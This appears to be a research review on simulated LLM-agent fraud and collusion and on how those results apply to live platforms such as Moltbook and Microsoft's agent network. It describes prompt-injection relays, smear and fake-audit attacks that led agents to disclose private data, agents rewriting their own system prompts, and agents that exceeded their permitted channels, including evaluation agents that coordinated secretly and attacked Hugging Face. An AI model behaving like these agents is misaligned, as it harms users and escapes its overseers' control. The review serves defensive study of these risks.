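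The prompt may also protect agents directly by reminding them that scams exist. The half-participation result helps separate this effect from that of sharing information. If the reminder fully protected participants and nobody else benefited, R_pop would be about 7.5%. Ren and colleagues describe the actual result as close to full participation and comparable to bans, which suggests that warnings also helped agents without the prompt. With only 100 users, the difference between 7.5% and about 3% could still be due to chance. A better control would remind agents about fraud without encouraging them to warn others.

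Warnings would spread less easily on a platform with separate communities, so a scammer could move to one that hasn't heard about the last fraud. The agents also face no penalty for false warnings. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment by Stoeckel and colleagues in the UK, Germany and Italy in which corrections from other users made both false and real news seem less accurate. A simulation of shared warnings should therefore also measure how often honest sellers and charities lose business to false alarms.

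### Adaptation after bans

Scammers who survive a round of bans have a reason to change their behaviour. In another experiment, Ren and colleagues removed a fifth of the malicious agents in each of five rounds and showed the remaining ones their banned accomplices' public posts. The monitor still banned no benign agents, but its average recall fell from roughly 90% to about 75%. The recall of 0.745 in the main results may come from this experiment, since it is so close to the lower figure. Recall also fell after bans in the thousand-account study, where malicious agents changed their behaviour in response to labels as well as bans.

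These results support the claim that malicious agents become harder to detect when they can learn from bans. The thousand-account study's software prompts them to adapt by reporting each ban and instructing them to avoid similar behaviour. This is realistic, since a real operator would notice which accounts had disappeared.

The speed of adaptation is much less certain. The simulation had only ten scammers, so a 15-point fall in recall amounts to one or two accounts per run, and Ren and colleagues don't report an error range. A simulated scammer receives feedback straight after a ban, while a real operator may take days to work out why an account was banned. But real operators have months to experiment, so they could adapt further than agents in a short run.

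The simulated platform's monitor uses the same model throughout and never learns from the scammers it missed, whereas a real platform can retrain its detector and combine it with other defences. A more informative experiment would let both the platform and the scammers adapt, and give the scammers a budget for replacement accounts. It should count new victims over time as well as recall, because a scammer who avoids a ban by posting fewer scams may also defraud fewer people.

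## What has been seen when agents meet on live systems?

Researchers could check a simulated fraud rate directly only on a live platform where they knew which accounts were malicious and could count the users who lost money. None of the cases below meets both conditions. In laboratory deployments, researchers know who the attackers are but test only a few agents. Open platforms have far more agents, but nobody knows for certain who controls them.

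### Six agents and twenty researchers

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each could run commands on its own virtual computer and used email and the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes trying to break them. They found at least ten significant security breaches.

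The attackers here were people, and no agent had a harmful goal. The attackers reached the agents mostly through ordinary chat messages and email. But the agents had much more power than simulated users do, since they could run any command and rewrite their own instructions. The set-up also went against OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly, so it was easier to attack than a carefully run deployment.

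In one case, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a made-up password secret, and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, it suggested resetting its email account, asked for confirmation, and went ahead, which cut it off from its own mail. The harm came only after repeated requests, as it does in most of the simulated frauds. One case isn't enough to tell whether the agent became more compliant or the researcher had more chances to succeed.

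Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen. A success rate would mean little anyway, because the researchers chose what to try and could keep going until something worked.

Their agents also needed a lot of supervision. They rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work alone, and usually asked a person for detailed instructions. One agent, told to check its email and reply where appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. This resembles the repetition that held back several models in the fraud study, and supports the suspicion that a simulated scammer with no operator does less damage than one with a person correcting its mistakes.

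### A network with a wallet and a marketplace

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes the closest live counterpart to the fraud study, an internal Microsoft platform. More than 100 agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, each acted for a person. They had a public forum, private messages, a wallet and a marketplace. The platform had some of the frictions the simulations lack, including a 30-minute wait between posts and a reputation system that restricted agents with low scores. The agents had been interacting for weeks before the researchers attacked.

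| Attack | What the attacker did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | Sent one agent a message asking for private wallet data and telling it to pass the request on | All six agents in the test group disclosed data and forwarded the message |
| Smear | Got one agent to post a false accusation about another, then nudged a few others to support it | 299 comments from 42 agents |
| Fake audit | Used three accounts that vouched for one another | "Many" agents disclosed private information |
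| Go-between | Asked one agent to interview another as its "onboarding buddy" | Medical details and an emergency contact disclosed over five messages |

The smear on Microsoft's platform supports a mechanism in the thousand-account study, where likes and favourable comments make a false post look widely believed. Agents on the platform also invented evidence against the accused agent. A single attacker among more than 100 agents was enough to start the smear, which is evidence against a general rule that a lone malicious agent reduces misinformation. However, the attacker worked through other agents, while the lone agent in the simulation did its own posting.

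One agent wrote 108 of the 299 comments, and the other 41 averaged fewer than five each. Activity was much more even in both OASIS collusion studies.

In the fake audit, three accounts contacted one victim within eight seconds, and each said the other two could confirm the story. This shows that false corroboration can work on a live network. Microsoft Research doesn't report what happened when a single account made the same request, so it's unclear how much the extra accounts helped. Because one operator planned the whole approach, we also don't know whether a group without a leader would have done better.

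Another target of the fake audit ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions it follows. Both OASIS studies treat changing another agent's prompt as privileged access and rule it out. Here an ordinary message was enough, because the victim had a tool for editing its own instructions. What an attacker can do through ordinary channels therefore depends partly on what the victims can do.

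The relay succeeded six times out of six, but its underlying success rate is uncertain. Even six independent successes would give a Wilson interval of 61% to 100%, and these weren't independent, since each agent received the message only because the one before had forwarded it. The agents gave away data rather than money, so the result can't be compared with R_pop.

Microsoft Research also saw a few agents begin to post security warnings without being told to. One wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when refusing attacks that had worked before. This fits the fraud study's finding that shared warnings reduce fraud, and it suggests that a few agents posting warnings may be enough to help protect others. But there was no comparison network without warnings, so it's impossible to say how many of the refusals the warnings caused.

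The smear shows that the same defence can also do harm, which the fraud study didn't measure. The smear took the form of a warning about a suspicious agent, and when one agent called the thread a witch hunt, others voted it down.

Microsoft contrasts the live network with its own simulated marketplace. In the simulation, smaller models such as GPT-4o were vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in a message for instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. On the live network, even GPT-5 struggled. Stronger models may therefore not protect users as well as they did in the fraud study. But the two tests used different models and different attacks, so the contrast doesn't show that moving to a live network made the agents more vulnerable.

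### Who is posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) lists its channels as posts, comments, votes and direct messages, much the same as in the simulations. Meta bought the site in March. According to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), from the Brazilian magazine Exame, it reported 2.92 million registered agents on 1 October, of which 214,000 (7.3%) were verified as belonging to a person.

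The number of registered accounts is a poor guide to the number of independent participants. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million early accounts, an average of 88 each. A person may also have written a post that appears under an agent account. Anyone with the right key could post through the account directly, and people can pass the test meant to keep them out, either by hand or with an LLM's help.

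Li tried to separate agents from people by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post more regularly than one that a person prompts now and then. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts about every four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.25. Li counts a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

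These thresholds probably undercount autonomous agents, because an agent can wake up on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts at a random share p of its check-ins, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71, which puts it in the uncertain group. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its check-ins. Outages can also raise the score. The site went offline for 44 hours in early February. If the calculation includes that gap, an agent with 20 other gaps of exactly four hours would score about 1.4 and look human-influenced.

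Li uses the outage to check the method, since every account had to log in again afterwards. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, which suggests that people actively running their agents came back first. But Li explains a later rise in regular posting by saying that scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before people returned. These explanations conflict, which weakens the check. Measures based on post content and account owners didn't match the timing either.

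A malicious account on Moltbook may therefore be an LLM agent, a script or a person typing. The difference hardly matters to a user who loses money, but it means researchers can't use Moltbook to learn what LLM agents do when left to themselves. They can still use it to learn which kinds of abuse occur on a platform full of agents.

### How common are attacks, and do they spread?

The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used an LLM to classify 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first seventeen days and labelled 18.28% as harmful. Most of these were manipulative (12.88% of all posts) or toxic (3.7%). Only 3,378 posts, or 1.48% of the total, were malicious, meaning scams, attempts to steal passwords and similar abuse. The figure for malicious posts is more reliable than the one for manipulative posts, because a security expert reviewed the malicious posts and the company warns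 that its manipulative category may be too broad.

On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to one operator published 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. If the classifier labelled all 7,179 harmful, they made up 17% of the harmful posts, and excluding them would lower the harmful share of all posts from 18.3% to 15.6%.

Ren and colleagues forbid this kind of flooding in their simulations. That restriction was unrealistic for Moltbook, which did not limit how fast an account could post at the time, but it would be more realistic for an established platform.

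Two accounts wrote about 100 scam posts each on automated trading signals, which together made up 6.13% of the malicious posts. Another 3.32%, linking to cryptocurrency scams, came from 112 accounts with about one such post each. A detector that looks for very active accounts could catch the first group and miss the second. 10a Labs didn't measure how many agents followed the malicious instructions or lost anything, so these percentages aren't fraud rates.

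Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, measured how other accounts responded to posts over nine days. Posts that their detector flagged as attacks had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for normal posts. They conclude that the platform rewards attacks. But four of the attack posts had a combined score of about 2.8 million. The data contain at most 15,915 attack posts, so without those four the average would be 136 or less.

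The four scores look artificial. The highest was 730,718, on a platform where the dataset contains only 27,269 agents. Three of the four accounts behind these posts, SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, are among four that Li identifies as a bot farm. The high scores may therefore show that somebody could manipulate the voting, not that other agents found the posts persuasive. Comment counts are better evidence. Attack posts averaged 8.0 comments and normal posts 3.8, and the attack-post average would still be above 7 without the four outliers.

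Of the replies to attacks, 4.9% were compliant, 7.5% were warnings or reports, and 17.0% discussed the attack as an interesting idea. A compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent did what the attacker wanted. The low share of warnings suggests that agents on live systems might not take part in sharing warnings as much as agents did in the fraud study's test.

In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) studied whether coordination brings a post more attention. They looked for bursts in which at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same post within ten minutes, then compared these posts with others from the same community and period. Posts with a burst had 506% more engagement in their first five days and appeared 243% more often in snapshots of the site's feeds.

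The first figure is partly true by definition, because the burst itself counts as engagement. A burst also doesn't have to involve coordination. Zhang and colleagues found that half of the posts with comments got their first one within 16 seconds, so five quick responses to a popular post may be normal. Mukherjee and colleagues tried six definitions of a burst, and this one gave the largest increases. The other five gave increases of 352% to 487% in engagement and 102% to 185% in appearances.

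The exposure figures are also inconsistent. Mukherjee and colleagues report 5,479 coordinated posts and say that 87% of them, or almost 4,800, appeared in at least one snapshot, but the snapshots contain only 3,100 entries in total. The study is therefore only weak support for the simulated finding that a coordinated group can make its posts more visible. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the link as an association and warn that coordination may be harmless.

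### Busy accounts and short conversations

Moltbook differs most clearly from the simulations in how unevenly activity is spread across agents. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, the top 1% of agents account for 29% of all engagement. In the thousand-account study, every agent has the same chance of acting, so the busiest 1% would account for only about 3% of actions over a hundred steps. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports a similarly uneven pattern among about 185,000 active agents and notes that human communities have it too.

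The concentration of posting also changes over time. Exame found that the ten busiest accounts wrote 6% of sampled posts while Moltbook was going viral, but 52% between June and September. A simulation calibrated to the site in February would have been badly out of date by summer.

The bot farm that Li identified was even more concentrated. Its four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests a script was working through a list. Their share of comments then fell to 0.5%.

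If one operator controlled all four accounts, this was a centralised group, the kind that did worse in the thousand-account study. Moltbook has no matched leaderless group for comparison. Ren and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to agents under one leader coming to behave alike, but the farm's comments were more varied than those of other accounts. An operator can apparently keep central control and still vary the text, for example by giving each account several prompts. Li also considers it possible that several people were involved.

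Coordinated accounts are common on the site. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. The largest operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names. The 13.7% is close to the 9% and 10% of malicious accounts in the two OASIS studies, but the figures are not directly comparable because not all coordinated accounts are malicious. Someone can run numbered accounts for harmless reasons.

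The conversations on Moltbook are also much shorter than those in the fraud study. Zhang and colleagues report that 88.8% of comments answered the original post and only 0.09% were two or more levels deeper. When one agent replied to another, the second agent ever replied back in only 4.1% of pairs. If agents on a real platform rarely answer one another, scammers would start fewer private conversations than the simulation suggests. But these figures cover only public comments, and agents might behave differently in direct messages.

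### What company threat reports leave out

AI companies can sometimes see how a person uses their models to run an operation. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to manage more than 100 political accounts on Facebook and X, and to decide when they should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral.

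That is about as many malicious accounts as in the thousand-account study, on platforms with hundreds of millions of users or more. It confirms that a person can use an LLM to coordinate a group of this size through ordinary channels. It doesn't show that the group changed anyone's mind, since a user who interacts with an account may be arguing with it.

Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a Telegram bot that helped people write messages for romance scams and had more than 10,000 monthly users. That number counts the bot's customers rather than victims, so it can't be used as a fraud rate. It suggests that many scammers use AI to help write messages but still run the scams themselves, unlike the scammer agents in the fraud study, which ran unattended.

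Such reports, like OpenAI's threat reports, cover only operations that a company detected and chose to describe. Suppose 80 crude operations reach 1,000 people each and 20 careful ones reach 50,000 each. If the company detects half of the crude operations and one in twenty of the careful ones, it finds 40 crude operations and 1 careful one. Those 41 operations reached an average of about 2,200 people, compared with 10,800 for all 100.

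The bias could also be in the opposite direction if large operations attract more complaints and are easier to find. A company also sees little of what happens with models it doesn't host. DeepSeek-R1, the most successful model at scamming in the fraud study, is open-weight, so a criminal can run it on private hardware. The lack of a large, successful LLM fraud ring in the company reports is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

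Moltbook has a milder version of the same problem. Researchers can examine all public posts, but they find coordinated groups through duplicate text, numbered names or suspicious timing. They would probably mistake a group of well-disguised agents for ordinary users.

### Agents outside their permitted channels

In the OASIS studies, an agent can take only the actions built into the software. Two reports from August 2026 show that agents with real tools don't always stay within the limits set for them.

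The first, by the evaluation organisation METR, concerns the incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored.

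In the second, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs (8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 14%). The rate applies only to the models and tasks in that test.

Neither case involved persuading a user to pay, so we can't tell from them whether the simulated fraud rates are too high or too low. But they are a reason to doubt the assumption that an attacker stays inside the interface. A malicious agent with real tools might acquire resources that the simulated scammers lack, perhaps without its operator asking it to.

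The Hugging Face incident is much better evidence than the fraud study that agents can coordinate on a large scale without instructions. But it was a single event in which the agents could influence one another, so the 700 participants aren't 700 independent observations, and 700 out of 1,200 isn't a rate that applies elsewhere.

### The cases and the simulations compared

| Case | Who was malicious | Channels | What researchers measured | Supports | Contradicts or challenges | Leaves untouched |
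|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Human researchers | Chat and email | Individual security failures | Persistent requests can lead to harm | Agents working well without supervision | Fraud rates, collusion between agents |
| Microsoft Research | Researchers using one or a few accounts | Forum, private messages | Disclosures, comments, agents reached | False endorsement; shared warnings | The barrier between ordinary and privileged access | R_pop; the added effect of collusion |
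| Moltbook | People, scripts and possibly agents | Mostly public posts, comments and votes | Harmful posts, engagement, timing | Coordinated posts may gain visibility (weakly) | Equal activity; long exchanges, at least in public | Money lost, private messages |
| Company threat reports | Human operators using LLMs | Social media and messaging apps | Accounts, users and interactions in detected cases | One operator can coordinate about 100 accounts | Scammers working unattended | How common or successful undetected operations are |
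| METR's report | Agents with no instruction to attack Hugging Face | An unsanctioned message board and outside systems | Messages and participants | Agents can coordinate without instructions | Agents staying within the interface | Fraud and persuasion |
| UK AI Security Institute's report | Agents that exceeded their permissions | The internet | Unsanctioned actions per run | None of the fraud or misinformation findings | Agents staying within the interface | Fraud, persuasion and collusion |

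## How can a simulated result be applied to a real platform?

Nobody has published a fraud rate from a live platform that is comparable to R_pop, so anyone who wants a figure for a real platform has to derive it from a simulation. They can use a formula, which has strict conditions, or a much cruder rule of thumb.

### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects learned in experiments to a new population that researchers can only observe. This applies to fraud because researchers can add scammers to a simulated platform but can only observe fraud on a real one.

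Pearl and Bareinboim complain that most writing on external validity lists "threats", or things that may go wrong, and rarely states the assumptions that would justify applying a result in a new setting. One reason they give is that "threats are safer to cite than assumptions", since listing threats makes a researcher look prudent but stating an assumption invites criticism of it.

In the simplest case, the two populations differ only in how common certain kinds of people are. The effect in the target population is then:

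P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A probability in the population studied | Among simulated users |
| P* | A probability in the target population | Among users of the real platform |
| y | The outcome | A user loses money to a scammer |
| do(x) | Someone sets the treatment to x | Researchers add ten scammers per 100 users |
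| z | The group a person belongs to | How cautious the user is |
| P(y \| do(x), z) | The probability of the outcome in group z under the treatment | The simulated fraud rate in that group |
| P*(z) | The share of group z in the target population | The share of real users who are that cautious |
| Σ_z | Add up the results for all groups | Trusting, fairly cautious and very cautious users |

The "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. Platforms with many scammers may also have weak moderation, so a comparison of existing platforms would mix the effect of the scammers with the effect of the moderation. In a simulation, researchers add scammers and keep everything else the same.

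Suppose the three models that played the benign users in the fraud study represent three groups of people, and these groups make up 20%, 30% and 50% of a real population.

| Group | Model | Simulated R_pop | Assumed share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Qwen-2.5-32B | 11% | 20% | 2.2 points |
| Fairly cautious | Qwen-2.5-72B | 4% | 30% | 1.2 points |
| Very cautious | DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 50% | 0.5 points |
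| Everyone | | | 100% | 3.9% |

The estimate is 3.9%, about a third of the rate for the trusting group alone. Each simulated rate comes from only 100 users, and combining the three Wilson intervals gives a range of about 2.6% to 7.1%. This range covers only sampling error in the simulated rates.

### Why the estimate may be wrong

The shares in this example are invented. If half the population were trusting and a fifth very cautious, the estimate would rise to 6.9%. A survey could measure how cautious a platform's users are, but nobody has matched the three models to groups of people. Researchers could do this by showing the same scam messages to volunteers and to the models, and checking whether any group of volunteers pays as often as each model does.

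They would also have to choose z carefully. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes three ways in which populations can differ, and each has a counterpart in fraud:

| How the platforms differ | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The groups have different sizes | One platform has more cautious users | Weighting by group works |
| The marker for a group means something different | One platform gives "careful user" badges to almost everyone | Weighting by badges predicts a difference in fraud that may not exist |
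| The treatment changes z differently | Scammers increase the number of messages from strangers more on one platform | Ordinary message counts are the wrong weights, because researchers need the counts with scammers present |

The formula also leaves out how users affect one another's risk. It assumes that a trusting user faces an 11% risk whoever else is on the platform, but Ren and colleagues measured that rate in a population made up entirely of trusting users. In that run, ten scammers had about 24 private conversations. In a mixed population of 100, the scammers might learn to recognise the 20 trusting users and have all 24 conversations with them. At the same success rate of 45.8%, they would commit 11 frauds. If each fraud had a different victim, R_pop would be 11% instead of 3.9%. But if cautious users warned the trusting ones, R_pop could be lower than 3.9%.

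One remedy is to let z describe a whole community. Researchers could simulate communities where 10%, 20% and 50% of users are trusting, and weight each result by the share of the platform's users in similar communities. The simulated rates would then reflect how users influence their neighbours, but not how communities influence each other.

The formula can't yet be applied to the main collusion result, the 24-point effect of private coordination. That would require the fraud rate in each group both with and without coordination, and Ren and colleagues made that comparison only with users run on Qwen-2.5-32B.

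Weighting also can't supply a rate for people the simulation leaves out. The fraud study has no users over 65. If they made up 15% of a platform's users and 3.9% of everyone else paid, the overall rate could be from 3.3%, if none of the over-65s paid, to 18.3%, if all of them did.

People are only one of the four dimensions in Egami and Hartman's framework, and the others need different corrections.

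| Dimension | Possible difference | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | Real users are more cautious | Weight the rates of matched groups |
| Treatments | Real scammers use newer models and have a human operator | Run the simulation again with such scammers |
| Outcomes | A simulated transfer costs nobody anything | Compare it with payments by volunteers who can keep any money they don't send |
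| Contexts | Banks delay payments and platforms limit messages | Add these frictions at strengths measured on real systems |

### Multiplying by a safety factor

Reid and colleagues suggest a much simpler correction for simulations that model a specific real system. An analyst takes the failure rate p from the simulation and multiplies it by a safety factor n:

estimated rate in deployment = p × n

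An analyst can multiply the simulated rate by a factor n, which should be larger when they trust the simulation less. For example, if AI shopping assistants paid a fraudulent seller in 2% of simulated purchases and n were 3, their owner would plan for 6%.

The main weakness is that n has no measured basis. Reid and colleagues say what should make it larger or smaller, but give no values and no procedure for finding them. From an R_pop of 11%, one analyst might choose a factor of 2 and forecast 22%, while another might choose 5 and forecast 55%.

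The product can also exceed 100%. With a factor of 3, DeepSeek-R1's rate of 41% becomes 123%. Multiplying the odds instead of the probability avoids this:

adjusted rate = np / (1 − p + np)

For a rate of 41% and a factor of 3, this gives 68%. For a rate of 1%, it gives 2.9%, almost the same as simple multiplication. Neither version works when the simulated rate is zero, because both then give zero no matter how little the analyst trusts the simulation. The analyst could instead start from the upper end of the confidence interval, which is about 3% if none of 100 users paid.

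A safety factor above 1 also assumes that any error in a simulation is an underestimate. This may be reasonable for the systems Reid and colleagues had in mind, whose agents all belong to one organisation and face no attackers. A fraud simulation can either underestimate or overestimate the real result, because it leaves out real scammers' extra resources and the obstacles they face.

The rule can inflate the estimated benefit of a defence. When DeepSeek-V3 played the scammers, bans reduced R_pop from 15% to 3%. A safety factor of 2 changes those rates to 30% and 6%, which doubles the benefit from 12 percentage points to 24. An analyst who trusted the simulation less would use a larger factor, and the defence would look even better. A cautious analyst would instead assume that the defence works less well than it did in the simulation.

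Still, there is a good case for using the safety factor in planning when underestimating fraud would do much more damage than overestimating it. In that situation, it makes sense for a company to plan for more fraud than the simulation produced when it decides how many fraud investigators to hire or how much money to set aside for refunds. The rule also shows how much the analyst doubts the simulation, so a colleague can ask why n is 3 and not 10. But it is a poor basis for a forecast, or for any decision where overestimating fraud would also do serious damage, such as whether to adopt a policy that would ban many honest users.

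Planners could eventually base n on how earlier predictions compared with real results. Suppose three earlier simulations predicted failure rates of 2%, 4% and 5%, and the rates after launch were 3%, 10% and 6%. The ratios of actual to predicted rates are 1.5, 2.5 and 1.2. A cautious planner might then use 2.5 for the next system of the same kind, which would be better than guessing, even with only three cases.

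### Fitting the simulation and testing its predictions

The most convincing check is to fit a simulation to some of a platform's data and see whether it predicts the rest. Researchers might use records from January to June to set how active the simulated accounts are, how many strangers they contact and how often people reply. They would then keep these settings unchanged and predict the number of scam reports from July to September. The prediction should at least be more accurate than a simple guess, such as assuming each month will resemble the last.

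Fitting each step separately is safer than fitting only the final number of victims, because a simulation that matches the total can still mispredict the effect of a platform change, such as a new limit on messages. The withheld period should ideally include such a change. It should also fall after the language model's training data ends, because otherwise the training data may include accounts of the events being predicted.

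Researchers should also vary the prompts and models. Reid and colleagues recommend rewording agents' prompts without changing their meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour changes substantially. In the pricing experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents colluded more often with some prompts than with others, though with so few runs this could be chance. A fraud simulation with three scammer models, three victim models and three prompt wordings has 27 combinations, so running each five times takes 135 runs.

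Such a study should report the full range of results as well as the average. A confidence interval for a single set-up greatly understates the uncertainty if a reasonable change, such as using a different victim model, can divide R_pop by eleven.

Repeated runs are less useful for finding rare failures. If a failure happens in one run out of 200, a researcher who does 50 runs has a 78% chance of never seeing it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend provoking failures, for example by cutting off communication or adding an agent that malfunctions. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in normal use.

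When an LLM judges what happened in a run, Reid and colleagues advise comparing its judgments with those of human readers, and repeating the comparison whenever the judge or the simulated system changes. Without this check, a measured difference between two scammer models could come from how the judge interprets their writing styles.

### From simulation to deployment

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, with more harm possible at each stage. The table shows how these stages would apply to a company that wants to let AI assistants make payments on its platform.

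| Stage | What the platform might do | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and probing | Run copies of the assistant against simulated scammers | Small changes in wording produce large losses |
| Sandboxed testing | Use the real software and payment screens with fake money and no outside access | Losses differ greatly from the simulation |
| Pilot | Give a few thousand volunteers the assistant, with a low spending limit and staff checking payments | Losses fall outside the predicted range |
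| Full deployment with monitoring | Open it to everyone and track complaints, refunds and new kinds of scam | Losses rise, or a new scam gets through |

Reid and colleagues say that if a stage's results conflict with those of earlier stages, the organisation should find out why before moving on. It can do this most reliably if it records the expected loss rate, a range around it and the result that would count as a failure before the pilot begins. Otherwise almost any outcome can look like confirmation. If the simulation predicts that a defence will cut fraud by 80% and the pilot shows a 30% cut, the prediction has failed, even though the defence helps.

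The pilot itself can give misleading results. Reid and colleagues note that people may supervise a pilot more closely than the final system, which can hide problems between agents. Real scammers may ignore a pilot with a few thousand users because there is little money in it, then arrive in large numbers after the full launch. If only some users get a new defence, scammers may also move to the unprotected ones. The protected group would then lose less money while the platform as a whole lost as much as before. Assigning the defence to whole communities and tracking losses across the entire platform would make this shift easier to detect.

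A platform can apply the four stages to its own assistants and defences, but it can't control when criminals act. If a fraud is already happening, the platform may have to introduce a promising defence before the tests finish, monitor its use closely and learn from the results.

### Access to platform data

Platforms hold most of the records researchers would need for these checks. Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request non-public data, including some of these records, from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures platforms take against those risks. National regulators decide on the requests.

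This procedure became available on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules came into force, too late for either collusion study to use it. The Act also requires large platforms to give researchers access to public data, and the Commission has started enforcing this requirement. In October 2025, it announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made such access too difficult. In December, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including one over researchers' access to public data.

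For a fraud simulation, the most useful records would show how many strangers new accounts contact, how long scam accounts last, and how complaints changed after the platform introduced a restriction. Private messages would help too, but privacy makes them much harder to share. To avoid sharing them, the platform could run the simulator on its own servers and release only the size of the prediction errors.

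Even full cooperation from platforms would leave gaps in the data. Banks and payment companies usually know whether a victim actually lost money, but Article 40 doesn't cover their records. Article 40 also exempts small platforms, probably including Moltbook, although researchers would most like to study how agents deal with other agents on forums like it.

### How a risk assessment used the collusion results

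A formal risk assessment has already used the fraud simulation as evidence. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), whose authors include several of the fraud researchers, evaluated AI models for seven kinds of risk. For most of these risks, it placed models in a green zone (suitable for routine use), a yellow zone (in need of stronger safeguards) or a red zone (development or deployment should stop).

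For collusion, the lab assigned no zone and set no threshold. It explained that the risk also depends on people and society, so a threshold based on a model's capabilities couldn't represent all of it. This was the right decision, because a rule such as "yellow above an R_pop of 10%" would have put DeepSeek-V3 in the yellow zone with one set of simulated victims and in the green zone with the other two.

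The lab also acknowledged that its experiments may leave out authentication, other frictions and collaboration across platforms, but some of its conclusions are much less cautious. It calls the rise in R_pop from 17% without private coordination to 41% with it "compelling evidence" that DeepSeek-R1's success depends on collusion "rather than individual agent capabilities". But no other model in the assessment scored higher than 17% even with private coordination, so DeepSeek-R1's own ability matters too. A comparison using one scammer model also can't support the lab's broader claim that collusion turns individual risk into systemic risk.

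The lab also warns that safety scores for collusion are gradually declining in newly released models. The score is one minus R_pop, so readers can check this claim against the published rates. The eight set-ups that use models from 2024 defrauded an average of 2.6% of users, and the 13 that use models from 2025 defrauded 10.1%, or 7.5% without DeepSeek-R1. The newer models did more damage within the simulation, but "gradually" suggests a steadier trend than the figures show. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 date from the same month but had very different rates. The comparison is also weak evidence of whether the risk to real users grew by a similar amount, because every model faced the same simulated victims.

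The safety score can be misleading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defrauded 17% of users and succeeded in 64% of its private conversations, yet it scores 0.83 and the lab places it among the "high-safety" models. In the later fraud paper, Ren and colleagues present the same figures as a sign of significantly higher fraud success. The simulation alone doesn't justify either description, because nobody has established what level of R_pop would be acceptable.

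The assessment does clear up two puzzles in the fraud paper. Weaker models had victims without any successful private conversations because some users sent money in response to public posts. The assessment also gives Claude 4 Sonnet an R_pop of 11%, which matches the safety score in the fraud paper's appendix and suggests that the 17% in that paper's main table is a mistake.

Version 1.5 of the assessment, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), updates five of the seven risk areas, but not collusion. It tests newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro for other risks but doesn't repeat the fraud simulation with them, so the 2025 figures are the assessment's most recent evidence on collusion.

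The new version includes a test that uses material from a live platform. Liu, Yu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents read Moltbook and rewrite the file that describes their own character, then tested whether the agents had become easier to manipulate with hidden instructions. The attack success rate fell by between 3.33% and 20%, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that reading the forum, where 38% of the top posts dealt with safety or attacks, made the agents somewhat more cautious.

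The Moltbook study tested only a few open-source models and changes to a single file, so its conclusion that Moltbook doesn't make agents less safe is too broad. But its design would also suit fraud research. Researchers could let simulated users read real scam reports from a platform and then measure whether the same scammers still defraud as many of them, without exposing real people to a scam.
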